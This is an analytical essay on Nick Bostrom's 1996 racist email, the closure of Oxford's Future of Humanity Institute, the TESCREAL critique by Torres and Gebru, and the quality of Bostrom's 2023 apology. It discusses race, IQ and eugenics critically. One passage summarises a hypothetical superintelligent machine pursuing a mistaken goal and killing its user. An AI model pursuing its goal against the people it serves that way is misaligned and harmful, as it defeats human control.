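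By June 2022 the institute was back to its 2017 staffing level. Tanya Singh, who had run much of its administration and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left that month, and the faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator. That autumn Sam Bankman-Fried's businesses collapsed in a fraud. He had promised large sums to longtermist projects, and several of the institute's staff had travelled to the Bahamas to discuss them with his team.

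The faculty imposed the freeze two years before Torres found the email, so the email cannot have caused it. By the time the email could have had any effect, the institute was already losing staff and could not easily replace them.

### The call for a new director

In March 2023, while Bostrom was suspended, an anonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that he should step down as director but remain a professor and continue his research at the institute as a senior fellow. Most of the argument was about his management. According to the writer, Bostrom had gone through five to ten administrators in a decade because he micromanaged them, and he had discouraged efforts to get on with the university. The writer said this had led to the freeze, which would last as long as Bostrom was director.

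The writer treated the apology as further evidence of poor management. Bostrom had apparently published a major statement on race without asking colleagues or a communications specialist to check it. He now had to repair relations with the university, his staff, funders and other research centres, and the writer thought he was the wrong person to do it. One of the institute's few remaining biosecurity researchers had just resigned, complaining of Bostrom's "careless attitude" to social justice and human decency.

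Several people who had worked at the institute agreed. One called the lack of vetting "pretty disqualifying" for someone in such a prominent position, regardless of what the apology said. Another, a research scholar there from 2018 to 2020, had never heard anyone suggest that Bostrom should leave and doubted that the institute could function without him. A former senior colleague thought that nobody else could have created the institute. He argued that universities push researchers towards conventional work and that Bostrom had resisted because he was stubborn, which also made him difficult. He suggested appointing a second director with real power to deal with the university.

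Other commenters had come to oppose a resignation because of the apology. One had thought a few months earlier that Bostrom should resign, but now feared that his resignation would teach people that public pressure could get a thinker dismissed, and suggested that he wait until it was clear he was not giving in. Another said several people believed that Bostrom might once have considered resigning but was less likely to do so after the apology. If they were right, the email made it harder to bring about the resignation that many of his critics thought could save the institute.

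The anonymous writer's account of the administrators is hard to check. The criticism of Bostrom's dealings with Oxford is better supported, because Cotton-Barratt had made it under his own name 19 months earlier, when the email was not an issue. In the final report, Sandberg also admitted that the institute had not invested enough in "university politics and sociality", had kept an informal structure for too long as it grew, and had several times misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages.

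### What closed the institute

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come to collect his computer. In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty and did not mention the email.

Oxford has not explained the decision publicly. Cherwell's *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University* quotes a spokesperson who called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied that it regularly considered "the best structures" for its research. Bostrom told Ough that Oxford had privately given him a reason, that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and had said the email was not a factor when he asked.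 According to Ough, Oxford has not contradicted this.

Oxford's reported denial that the email led to the institute's closing is weak evidence. The public knows of it through Bostrom, who had an interest in it. The university also had a reason to deny any connection, because it had cleared him only months before and would have appeared to be punishing him after all if it had said it closed his institute over the same email.

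Torres has said that, as they understand it, the email was the "last straw". This is a more modest claim than that the email closed the institute, because it implies that there were already serious problems. It is compatible with the freeze and with everything that former staff have said about the faculty. But showing that it is true would require evidence that the faculty would have renewed the contracts in late 2023 if the email had never come to light. Torres took no part in that decision, and no published account from anyone who did supports the claim.

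The former staff are not neutral either. Sandberg leaves the email out of his account of the institute's final years and his list of its failures, but he was Bostrom's friend and had posted the apology for him. Every former staff member Ough spoke to believed the freeze was meant to throttle their work. The chair of the faculty declined to comment, so little of the faculty's side is on record. *Asterisk*, the magazine that published Ough's first account, receives money from Open Philanthropy, once the institute's largest donor.

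The Global Priorities Institute, which also had close ties to effective altruism, belonged to the same faculty and was still operating when Bostrom's institute closed. Ough describes it as less zany and easier for other academics to understand. Its survival suggests that the faculty tolerated longtermist research but objected to something about how Bostrom's institute worked. Four months after the closure, Oxford announced a new laboratory in the faculty for philosophical work on AI, with entirely different staff, so the university evidently still wanted research on the subject.

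Toby Ord, a philosopher who had worked at the institute for most of its existence, gave a eulogy when its staff met in a pub to mark its closing. He called the closing "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. In a reflection quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, Sandberg compared Oxford to a coral reef and the institute to a fish that had grown too big for its hole.

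The email probably did not determine whether the institute would close, but it may well have made the institute harder to save. Senior staff had discussed handing management to a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university altogether. Each plan required goodwill from Oxford or a director who could negotiate. For seven months of 2023 Bostrom could not speak to his colleagues, and the affair had further damaged the institute's reputation. Still, the faculty had shown little sign of lifting the freeze in the two years before the affair, and the staff were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford.

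### Bostrom since the closure

Bostrom was working on a book in an Alpine chalet when the institute closed. He told Ough that he was relieved, because he had expected the faculty to let the institute "bleed out". He wished he had closed it himself in 2019 or 2020.

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people would do with their lives if the development of superintelligent AI went well. He told Ough that he had concentrated on the dangers in his earlier work because they seemed more urgent, and that he wrote this book to describe the possible benefits in more detail, not because he had become more optimistic. Ough thinks it may be Bostrom's last book, since Bostrom expects advanced AI to arrive soon and prefers projects he can finish more quickly.

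Bostrom has not returned to university life. He called himself "a free man" and said he had had his "fill of academia". His website still includes the 2023 statement, with the email and the extract from Oxford's finding. It also includes Ough's chapter on the institute, which covers the email and the criticism of Bostrom's management.

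## The case that the email is part of a pattern

Torres's case against Bostrom depends less on the 1996 email than on what he published afterwards. In Truthdig, Torres wrote that people make mistakes, that a single statement should not define someone's life, and that a person can say something racist without being a racist. They had meant the email as background to "everything Bostrom's written since then". In a follow-up there, *Longtermism and Eugenics*, Torres called the email their "point of departure". That makes it sound more important, but the two descriptions are compatible, because the email made Torres suspicious of the later work and they thought that work confirmed their suspicion.

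Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), had already argued on Twitter that longtermism was "eugenics under a different name". She and Torres went on to develop the argument together. It has four steps:

1. In the 1996 email, Bostrom stated a view about race and intelligence.
2. In his later work, he returned to the same concern in more academic language.
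3. In the 2023 statement, he apologised for the email without withdrawing the view.
4. The ideas behind it passed into longtermism and into work on AI risk.

Nobody disputes step 1, since Bostrom wrote that he thought the sentence was true. The rest of the argument is cumulative. Each later text might be harmless, but a reader who knows what Bostrom wrote in 1996 has some reason to read an ambiguous passage less charitably. People often reason this way and are often right to, but they risk counting the email twice. If a reader needs the email to find a racial meaning in a later passage, that passage is not independent evidence that Bostrom kept the view.

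### The "dysgenic" passage of 2002

Torres relies most on a passage in the paper that introduced the idea of existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) lists ways humanity might die out or lose its potential, one of them headed "'Dysgenic' pressures". Bostrom suggested that an advanced civilisation might need enough "intellectually talented individuals". It seemed to him that in some places people with greater intellectual achievements were having fewer children. Over a long period, he wrote, humans might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species".

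Torres quotes from this opening paragraph but leaves out the next three, in which Bostrom gave reasons not to worry. He wrote that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century (the Flynn effect), although researchers had not settled whether people were really becoming more capable. He also wrote that genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes associated with intellectual capacity, health and long life, and that human evolution seemed much too slow to have a significant effect before other developments made the issue moot. Anyone who knows the passage only from Torres will think Bostrom was more alarmed than he was.

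Bostrom's hedges only partly help his case. He classed the scenario as a "crunch", in which humanity survives but never develops into something posthuman, and he thought crunches much less likely than sudden extinction. But he put it third of the five crunches, above the possibility that the necessary technology is too difficult, and he wrote later in the paper that he had tried to order his lists roughly by probability. That is a strangely high place for a danger he had just called too slow to matter. Still, he included some very speculative dangers in the paper. His third cause of sudden extinction was that people are living in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down.

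Bostrom does not mention race in the passage. Torres sees a racial link because white people at the time tended to have fewer children than other groups. However, the passage could also mean that high achievers have fewer children than others in their own ethnic group. Only the email favours Torres's reading over this one, since nothing in the passage's wording does.

Torres has a better point about the word "dysgenic", which eugenicists used throughout the twentieth century. Worries about dysgenic trends helped motivate forced sterilisation, and California sterilised about 20,000 people against their will between 1909 and 1979. Bostrom used the word without discussing this history. He did put it in quotation marks, and the technology he mentioned would give parents a choice rather than restrict who could have children.

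Later research has made the worry itself less convincing. *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967* (Kolk and Barclay, 2019) found that men who scored higher on the intelligence test they took for military service tended to have more children. Many earlier studies had found the opposite, so Bostrom was reasonable to write "in some places", but the Swedish result shows that the relationship can reverse in a modern society.

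### The embryo paper of 2014

In 2014 Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, published a paper on choosing embryos for intelligence. In vitro fertilisation often produces several embryos. If a clinic could estimate the child's IQ from each embryo's genes, the parents could implant the one with the highest estimate. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that choosing the best of two embryos would add about 4 IQ points on average, and choosing the best of ten about 11.5.

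Torres cites a much larger gain, up to 130 points, from a more speculative procedure. Scientists would turn stem cells from the chosen embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and select again. They would repeat this ten times before anyone was born.

A couple choosing among their own embryos is comparing potential siblings, so the choice does not involve ranking races. Torres quotes nothing about race from the paper. Someone can believe that genes affect IQ within families without believing that they explain differences between racial groups. Genes could account for much of the difference between two sisters, while poverty and bad schools accounted for all of the difference between two populations. The 2014 paper is good evidence that Bostrom thought intelligence valuable and partly heritable, but very weak evidence that he still believed the sentence.

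The paper supports the charge of eugenics better than the charge of racism. Bostrom wrote in the 2023 statement that he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", citing the atrocities committed in its name. He did favour wide parental choice, including some choices that would count as enhancement rather than treatment. If eugenics means trying to improve a population's inherited traits, a couple who want a clever child are not necessarily practising it, because they may not care about the population. But Shulman and Bostrom also considered what widespread selection would do for society, which brings their subject closer to that definition.

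In an interview by Sirius (2023), *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres said that altering genes that children inherit could be permissible in certain circumstances to prevent terrible diseases. Their main fear was that it would open the door to enhancement. Torres and Bostrom therefore disagree mainly about how far parents should be able to go. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Transhumanism is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals* (2023) is harsher. It argues that transhumanism is eugenic in itself, and that its prejudice against disabled people cannot be understood separately from white supremacy.

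### The 2017 chapter with Sandberg

The third text is a book chapter by Bostrom and Sandberg. Truthdig quotes them as writing that "IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies". This claim is broader than the 2002 claim about "some places", and they supported it with three papers from the 1970s and 1980s.

According to Torres, one of those papers does discuss race. The paper reported that black people scored about three-quarters of a standard deviation lower than white people on vocabulary tests, which it described as good measures of general intelligence. It said that "nonwhites average more children and lower test scores", and that some earlier researchers missed the negative relationship between test scores and number of children partly because they left out nonwhite people.

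This is the closest that any of the three later texts comes to the subject of the email, and a reader has to follow a citation to find it. Scholars often cite a study for one result without accepting the rest, and a survey of a whole country should include everyone who lives there. But the study's racial comparison helped produce the result that Bostrom and Sandberg were citing. Their failure to look for newer evidence or warn readers about the old suggests that they were careless about the history of this research, but it does not show that they believed one race was less intelligent than another.

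The chapter's date may also mislead, because the chapter appears to be a reprint of "The Wisdom of Nature", which first came out in 2009. In it, Bostrom and Sandberg ask why evolution has not already provided a given enhancement if it would be good for people. One possible answer is that evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, which need not be what people value. A trait that people value but that is associated with having fewer children would illustrate this well, and an author could use the example without wanting anyone to have more or fewer children.

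### Ranking people and ranking races

Whether these texts form a pattern depends on how one describes it. Bostrom kept writing about how intelligent people are, how much genes contribute and what a society gains from having more intelligent members. Anyone who objects to valuing people by their IQ can fairly group the email with the later work. But the email was racist because of what it said about differences between races, and apart from one citation, none of the three later texts concerns that subject. Many early twentieth-century eugenicists believed both that society should breed for intelligence and that some races had less of it, but a person can hold the first belief without the second.

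Torres also quotes two passages in which Bostrom rejected racism. In "Transhumanist Values" he listed racism among "unacceptable" attitudes. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, most of which he wrote, condemned the coercion in the old eugenics programmes and rejected their "racialist and classist assumptions". Torres thinks the movement's conduct contradicts these statements.

Bostrom wrote these passages long before anyone confronted him with the email, so they were not a response to the 2023 scandal. But transhumanists had another motive to distance themselves from racism. Extropians were already worried in 1996 that journalists might call them "neo-eugenics, racist, neo-nazi", according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a sympathetic summary of Gebru and Torres's work.

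The two rejections also differ in strength. Bostrom could have called racism unacceptable in "Transhumanist Values" and still believed the email's sentence about intelligence, because the email defined a racist narrowly. The reference to "racialist" assumptions is harder to reconcile with that sentence, because one of those assumptions was that some races were less intelligent by nature. That reference is better evidence that his published position had moved away from the email, though he could still have believed in an intelligence gap with other causes.

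### What the 2023 statement did not withdraw

Bostrom wrote in 2023 that he completely repudiated the email and that it did not accurately represent his views, "then or now". Read literally, this includes the email's claim that black people probably have a lower average IQ. But when he went on to give his actual views, he did not say whether he still believed that claim. Torres finds it hard to avoid concluding that he does. Another critic, in The Editorial Board's *Nick Bostrom's perfect congruence with bigotry*, also thinks he withdrew the slur but kept the idea in politer language.

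This suspicion is reasonable, since Bostrom could have removed it with one plain sentence, but it is not proof. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care sometimes causes "disparities in skills and cognitive capacity", and he called this a moral travesty. He left it to experts to debate whether genes also contribute to differences between groups. Someone hiding a belief in a genetic gap might write this, but so might someone with no opinion on the question.

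Torres treats the remark about genes as a continuation of the email, which did not mention them. Many readers were puzzled that Bostrom raised both genes and eugenics in the statement. In a note to the Truthdig article, Torres says Bostrom did so because of the series Torres was preparing. If that is right, Bostrom was answering an accusation he expected, and his choice of subjects is weak evidence of what had been on his mind since 1996.

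### Other Extropians and longtermists

Torres also argues that Bostrom's email was typical of the people around him. They quote Den Otter, a subscriber to the Extropians list, who ended a message by wishing for "the separation of the white and black races". The words are Abraham Lincoln's, from a speech in Springfield, Illinois, in July 1858. Den Otter may have quoted them because he agreed with them or to embarrass Lincoln's admirers. Torres adds that some subscribers objected, as some had to Bostrom.

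A year after the email, a group of Extropians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put a statement on their website and in a pamphlet for new students. They wrote that MIT lowered its admission standards for women and some minorities, and that the average woman there was therefore "less intelligent and ambitious" than the average man. They made a similar comparison between minority groups. This is a claim about the students MIT admitted. If a college accepted lower scores from one group, its students from that group would tend to have lower scores even if the wider populations did not differ. The group gives no evidence for its claim in the passage Torres quotes, and it told many new students that they were probably less able than their classmates. Torres does not connect the pamphlet with Bostrom.

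These examples show that Bostrom was not the only Extropian willing to write such things. But Torres chose them from a very large archive because they were offensive, so we can't infer from them how common such views were.

Torres has more examples from the later movement, but they vary in strength. In a chapter with the philosopher Julian Savulescu, Sandberg linked IQ to poverty, crime and dropping out of school. They took their data from *The Bell Curve* (1994), in which Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray also discussed race and intelligence. Sandberg thus twice helped support a general claim about IQ with a source that also compared races. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, suggested in *What We Owe the Future* that cloning brilliant scientists, or engineering people to be better at research, could keep technology advancing if the population shrank.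 This repeats the concern in Bostrom's 2002 passage that a civilisation might not have enough talented people, but does not mention race.

Torres's evidence about Yudkowsky is less convincing. In 2019 Yudkowsky was alarmed that IQ scores were falling in Norway, but he noted that the fall appeared within families and so was "not due to immigration or dysgenic reproduction". He was ruling out the explanation a eugenicist would probably have preferred. In 2012, asked how he would design a eugenics programme, he outlined one with taxes and payments that depended on how much a child would be likely to benefit society. Torres acknowledges that Yudkowsky was not seriously proposing it, but the answer does show how comfortable he was with the subject.

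In several of Torres's other examples, longtermists stayed silent about someone else's views. Bostrom, MacAskill, Yudkowsky and Toby Ord all appeared on Sam Harris's podcast after Harris had defended Murray there, and Torres knows of no leading longtermist who objected to Harris's views on race. But a guest may disagree with a host or know little about earlier episodes. Torres accepts that many effective altruists do not share these views, and claims only that some of the most influential ones "expressed, promoted or at least tolerated" them. The evidence that these influential figures tolerated such views is much better than the evidence that they held them.

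### The TESCREAL bundle

The publisher recalled in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that Torres and Gebru named the wider movement TESCREAL while Torres was editing the Truthdig series. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to transform the world abruptly. Modern cosmists want humans and digital minds to spread through the universe and remake it. Rationalists here are the community around the forum LessWrong, who try to correct their own errors in reasoning.

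Gebru and Torres published the full argument, which concerns the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. AGI usually means a system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. According to the summary in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they distinguish two waves of eugenics. Supporters of the first, which began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, tried to influence who had children. Supporters of the second, from the 1990s, hoped that genetic engineering and other technologies could improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres regard the seven ideologies as examples of this second wave and argue that all seven share ancestors and members, a belief in a coming utopia or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and rich supporters.

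The Extropians' 1996 messages are part of the evidence for discriminatory attitudes. Globaia says the Extropians included "leading figures" who ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom was still a student at the time, so he fits this description only in hindsight.

The claim about shared members is well supported. Yudkowsky, for example, was on the Extropians list before he founded LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The investor Peter Thiel gave the institute more than $1.6 million and also invested in the AI company DeepMind.

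The claim about shared ancestors is weaker. The proposed link is Julian Huxley, a biologist who promoted the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. Decades later, More gave the word its modern sense, but he could have used the same word without getting his ideas from Huxley. Effective altruists began largely with global poverty, which had little to do with Huxley. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces the framework behind much of the effort to build AGI to Anglo-American eugenics. A later reference article by Torres also traces the movement partly to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism.

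Torres has conceded a good deal about the differences among the seven groups. Sirius, who once edited a transhumanist magazine, told Torres that many of the transhumanists he knew were ordinary liberals. Torres agreed and said the term was supposed to capture a techno-utopian vision and "gesture at the worst aspects of that", which Torres thought had become the most influential. That is a fair purpose for a label, but a label with that purpose cannot show how typical the worst aspects are. Torres also said that the ideology drove the race to AGI, rather than AI in general, and that companies' desire for profit drove that race too.

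Some critics have gone further than Gebru and Torres. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports the claim that all concerns about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, are fundamentally rooted in eugenics. Gebru and Torres's argument does not depend on so broad a claim, and they accept that many people working on AGI don't know of these ideologies or share them.

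Ozy Brennan's reply to Torres, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* in Asterisk, is about Torres's treatment of moral philosophy. Torres criticises Yudkowsky, for instance, for arguing that it would be better to torture one person than to let an unimaginably large number of people get specks of dust in their eyes. Brennan answers that analytic philosophers have always used repugnant examples to test moral theories, and that Torres may be objecting to this way of doing philosophy as a whole. This is a good answer to the charge that such examples show the movement to be peculiarly callous, but it does not address the evidence about IQ and race.

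One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *conspiracy theories left futurism and the attack on tescreal* agreed that Torres and Gebru sometimes make false or misleading claims about the movement. But the commenter thought it more worthwhile to work on the underlying problem that some of effective altruists' best moral theories seem to justify atrocities in imagined cases.

Other scholars have built on the account. *Whose Safety?* (2026) combines it with the theorist Sylvia Wynter's work to argue that the "humanity" these movements promise to liberate leaves out black people. This shifts the argument from what a few men believed about IQ to who would benefit from their plans. Anita Say Chan's *Predatory Data* (2025), which Data & Society discussed with Gebru and Torres, compares eugenicists' methods of collecting data and making predictions with those of today's technology companies.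 Because the comparison is between methods, it does not depend on who belonged to which movement.

### Why the origin of an idea might matter

In May 2023 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, wrote about the danger of "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom. Gebru responded by posting the 1996 email and telling her readers to "take a good look". People of Color in Tech (2023) reported her criticism and said the ideologies behind such warnings had deeply racist foundations.

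Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Bostrom's warning about AI in *Existential Risks* shows why this is a mistake. He argued that people might accidentally give a superintelligent machine the wrong goal and that it might be powerful enough to achieve it. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. Critics can doubt that anyone could build such a machine or that it would behave this way. But the argument contains no premise about race, heredity or human IQ, so showing that Bostrom was wrong about these would not refute it.

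An idea's history can still matter. People who accept a claim because they trust the person who made it have reason to care about that person's judgement. The email is relevant to Bostrom's judgement, though more on questions of race than on the behaviour of machines. An idea's history can also reveal an assumption that people have stopped noticing. Gebru and Torres trace the movement's preoccupation with IQ to early eugenicists, and some arguments about superintelligence may depend on the idea that all minds fall somewhere on one scale. Readers can check the arguments for this assumption. Bostrom's example requires only a machine much better than people at achieving its goal.

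Transhumanism shaped Bostrom's definition of existential risk. He counted it as an existential disaster if people survived but never became posthuman, and he would hardly have done so unless he thought posthumanity desirable. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* recounts how Ord, MacAskill and other longtermists took up the term. Someone who does not want a posthuman future has good reason to question that part of the definition, but can still worry about extinction.

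None of this shows that the racial claim also became part of longtermism. The critic in The Editorial Board asserts that Bostrom's concern for future digital people is "closely tied" to a belief that people today are biologically unequal, but does not explain how. In his calculations about the future, Bostrom adds up lives without giving more weight to those of more intelligent people.

Gebru and Torres have an objection to AGI that does not depend on what they say about its history and eugenics. Engineers test a product against the job it is supposed to do. They argue that because developers intend AGI to do almost anything, nobody can specify a complete set of tests for it or show that it is safe. They recommend building systems with defined purposes instead. A person could accept their history and still think that developers can test general systems well enough.

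## The case that the apology was the greater fault

Many critics could forgive the 1996 email but not the 2023 statement. Bostrom was a student when he wrote the email, but he wrote the statement as the director of an Oxford institute, knowing that strangers would read it. Truthdig quotes Gebru as saying that the statement and Sandberg's Twitter thread were worse than the email, because they were what the men "came up with in preparation for publicity".

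Other people make similar allowances for youth and the passing of time. *A Tale of Two Tweets* (Dawson, Williams and Wilson, 2023) reports three experiments in which a total of 2,296 participants judged a public figure who had once tweeted racist statements. Participants were less harsh if more time had passed and if the person had been younger when tweeting. Politics also had a large effect. However old the tweets were, liberals saw less possibility of redemption for anti-black ones, while conservatives were less forgiving of anti-white ones. Both allowances apply to the 1996 email, which was 26 years old and written by a young man, but neither applies to the 2023 apology.

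Opinion on the Effective Altruism Forum was divided. The forum's *Bostrom apology* page lists the posts about the statement with their vote scores. A critical post by Habiba Banu has 231, and another by a member called titotal has 151. A post by a member called Cinera, who defended Bostrom, has 156. Readers could vote for as many posts as they liked, so the scores don't measure how many people took each side.

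### What Bostrom wrote

Bostrom spent three paragraphs on the list, the person searching its archive and his own fear of "smear campaigns" before he reprinted the email, and he apologised only after reprinting it. Banu found this cowardly, and thought Bostrom was being defensive when he dwelt on the email's age, other people's posts and what his enemies might do. Torres thought he wrote as if he were the victim. Bostrom was right that a critic had found the email and meant to write about it. But he predicted that people would frame his words "maliciously", and people could find this email racist without any malice. As titotal pointed out, nobody had attacked him unfairly yet, so he seemed to be accusing his readers in advance.

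Bostrom wrote that it would probably have been best for the list's posts to be "buried and forgotten". He meant the whole list, whose good ideas had since appeared elsewhere in more readable form, and he admitted that some of his own posts were silly, mistaken or offensive. That is a defensible opinion about old mailing lists, but by putting it at the start of an apology, he told readers that he would have preferred them never to find out.

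He then reprinted the email with the slur in full, which Torres also held against him. He had good reason to reprint the whole message, because people would have suspected him of softening it in a paraphrase. But he did not need to spell out the slur, since everyone would still have recognized it with most of its letters replaced by asterisks. He did warn readers that the material was unpleasant, but he added "read on at your peril", which was oddly jaunty for the occasion.

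The apology that follows the email is 56 words long. Bostrom called the email disgusting and the slur repulsive, apologised "unreservedly" and rejected the message "utterly". The wording is strong, but his claim that the email did not represent his views even in 1996 is difficult to believe, since he went on defending the sentence for a week. Perhaps he meant only that he had never hated black people. If he had believed the sentence and been wrong, saying so would have been more convincing. The same paragraph includes his unconfirmed claim to have apologised within 24 hours.

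After condemning unequal access to education, nutrition and health care, Bostrom wrote that he had given "many thousands of pounds" to charities working on the problem, and he named six. Among them, GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households, the Black Health Alliance works to improve black people's health, and the Iodine Global Network works to prevent iodine deficiency, which can impair children's brain development. The donations are some evidence that he took environmental causes of low ability seriously, because someone who thought genes explained everything would have little reason to fund work on iodine deficiency.

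Torres replied by recounting a lunch conversation at a 2017 workshop on existential risk in Sweden. A professor had told Torres that black people were genetically less intelligent, and that white people would give more to poor countries if they understood this. So a person can favour generous aid and still hold racist views. Bostrom's donations support what he wrote in 1996 about not wishing black people harm, but they don't show what he thought about their intelligence.

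Bostrom then left the question of genetic differences between groups to experts, because it was outside his expertise and did not particularly interest him. Torres objected that this left open a possibility for which there is no evidence. Banu was troubled that Bostrom discussed race and intelligence without mentioning the harm such ideas had done. Eugenicists had presented their racial beliefs as science, and American programmes had sterilised about 60,000 people. Banu thought people could raise the subject, but that they should know this history and show some feeling for those it had hurt.

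Although it is usually sensible to decline to give an opinion outside one's field, Bostrom had given one in 1996, and an apology for that email was the obvious place to say he should not have.

Torres wanted Bostrom to use this passage to denounce the claim about intelligence, while titotal thought he should not have brought up genes at all. Bostrom could have satisfied both critics by withdrawing the sentence and stopping there.

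Bostrom then discussed eugenics in a paragraph nearly four times as long as the apology. He explained that some bioethicists use the word broadly enough to include genetic screening for couples having in vitro fertilisation, recommended an encyclopedia article, and listed three of his own papers and a book he had co-edited. titotal called this an unrelated tangent and suggested imagining Bostrom reading the statement aloud to a black person, including the list of his publications on human enhancement.

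Another Forum member replied that the subject was relevant, because people had accused Bostrom of supporting eugenics and would do so again. titotal answered that in that case Bostrom was defending himself, not apologising, and that he should have shown kindness first and dealt with his accusers later. This was good advice, because Torres's article had not yet come out and Bostrom could have answered the charge of eugenics separately once somebody had made it in print.

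titotal went too far in one comparison, with a man who insults someone's mother for being fat, apologises for his language and then insists that her weight really is well above average. As a commenter objected, the statement contains nothing like this. Bostrom did not repeat the claim about race and IQ.

### How good an apology it was

titotal used a common four-part test, by which a person who apologises should acknowledge the offence, explain what happened, express remorse and offer to make amends. Philosophers have drawn up similar lists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Apology*, there is a growing consensus that an authentic apology includes an admission that the act happened and was inappropriate, acceptance of responsibility, regret and remorse, and an intention not to do it again.

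The strictest account of apology is by Nick Smith, a philosopher at the University of New Hampshire, whose book *I Was Wrong* (2008) sets out twelve conditions for a "categorical apology". A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes this as a benchmark for measuring real apologies, and values the book most as a "field guide" to inadequate ones. The journal's review of Smith's second book, *Justice Through Apologies*, points out that few apologies meet every condition and many don't need to. Bostrom's statement could therefore fall short of Smith's ideal and still be a decent apology, so the conditions are most useful for identifying what it lacked.

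Bostrom did acknowledge the offence. Smith (2013), in *Just Apologies*, asks whether an offender describes the act specifically and accepts blame instead of only expressing sympathy. Bostrom reprinted the email in full and apologised for writing it. He did not say that "mistakes were made" or that he was sorry "people were offended", as politicians and celebrities often do.

His explanation was much weaker. He told readers, accurately, that the email came from a thread about offensive styles of communication. But Smith also expects offenders to make clear why the act was wrong and which principles it violated. The statement's most serious fault was that Bostrom gave no reason for rejecting the sentence, so readers could not tell whether he now thought it false, unsupported, cruel or only badly put. The first requirement of Torres's own three-part test is a "clear and compelling case" that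 one understands why one's words were wrong or harmful, and Torres found virtually no evidence that Bostrom understood this.

Bostrom expressed remorse more than once and ended by apologising "truly and sincerely". Torres doubted that he felt much remorse, and cited a line Bostrom had added to his website about the world seeming like a conspiracy to distract people from what is important, sometimes by buzzing around their ears like "bloodthirsty mosquitos". Torres took the mosquitoes to mean Bostrom's critics. That may be right, but the line names nobody, and Bostrom could have been sorry for the email and also tired of hearing about it.

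A better reason for doubt is that Bostrom did not say whom he was apologising to. He described his own disgust at rereading the email, but not how a black reader might feel reading it. One of Smith's conditions is that the offender treat the victim as a moral equal who is owed an answer. The omission would matter in any apology, but especially in this one, because the email had belittled black people as a group.

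Bostrom offered no amends. He had made the donations for other reasons, before anyone confronted him, and he promised nothing new. One Forum commenter pointed out that amends are harder in public, where nobody can accept them on everyone's behalf and people may dismiss them as public relations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about apologies to whole nations. But Bostrom could have started with people he could meet, such as the black students in his own faculty.

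By titotal's test, Bostrom acknowledged the offence and expressed remorse, but explained only the circumstances and offered no amends. It was a poor apology, but failing to explain what was wrong with the email's claim that one race was less intelligent than another is not worse than making the claim. Gebru's argument is stronger as a criticism of Bostrom's judgement in 2023, when he had decades of experience and time to think.

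### What his defenders said

One commenter in *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* called the email horrible but said the apology "seems reasonable". Another Forum member questioned whether apologies should be graded at all, arguing that if a good apology follows known rules, an insincere person can follow them too, and that a clumsy but honest statement may reveal more about what its author thinks. titotal replied that the rules were about kindness, and that nobody was asking Bostrom to lie. Anyone can copy the form of an apology, but explaining why the sentence was wrong would have required Bostrom to commit to a reason, which readers could then have compared with his other writing.

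Cinera, a Nigerian who had moved to Britain as a student and was preparing to work in AI safety, wrote that the affair had slightly improved Cinera's opinion of Bostrom. Cinera was relieved that Bostrom had not professed a view he did not hold to please the public. Cinera thought that such honesty was especially valuable in people who plan for humanity's long-term future, and that it would be tragic if Bostrom's career suffered for it. Cinera also saw little value in judging him by an email he had sent as a student.

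One reply asked whether a man's sense of integrity was worth the harm to a movement that was trying to save children from malaria. Cinera answered that a movement whose leading thinkers distort their views will do less good. Another black member of the Forum wrote that Cinera did not speak for black people in general, and that most of the black people they had talked to were deeply hurt by the statement. The same member asked whether anyone would praise the integrity of a sincere Holocaust denier.

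The comparison shows that sincerity does not make a belief respectable, but it fits Bostrom poorly because he asserted no belief about race in the statement. Cinera's defence has a different weakness. Honesty could explain why Bostrom did not rule out a genetic cause, if he really had no opinion about it, but not why he raised the question or began with smear campaigns. One reply to Cinera listed changes that would have improved the apology without requiring him to write anything untrue, including not raising the question and not beginning with smear campaigns.

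Some defenders accused the critics of inconsistency. One critic had written that an apology within 24 hours came too soon to be credible, since Bostrom had endorsed the sentence so firmly the day before, and that an apology after 26 years did little to suggest genuine remorse. Another member asked what the right interval would be, perhaps a week or a month. The critic answered that the 26 years mattered only because Bostrom had waited until somebody threatened to expose him. That is a fair defence of the objection to the late apology. The objection to the early one is weak, because people often regret what they wrote the day before. And if Bostrom really did apologise in 1996, he had not waited 26 years.

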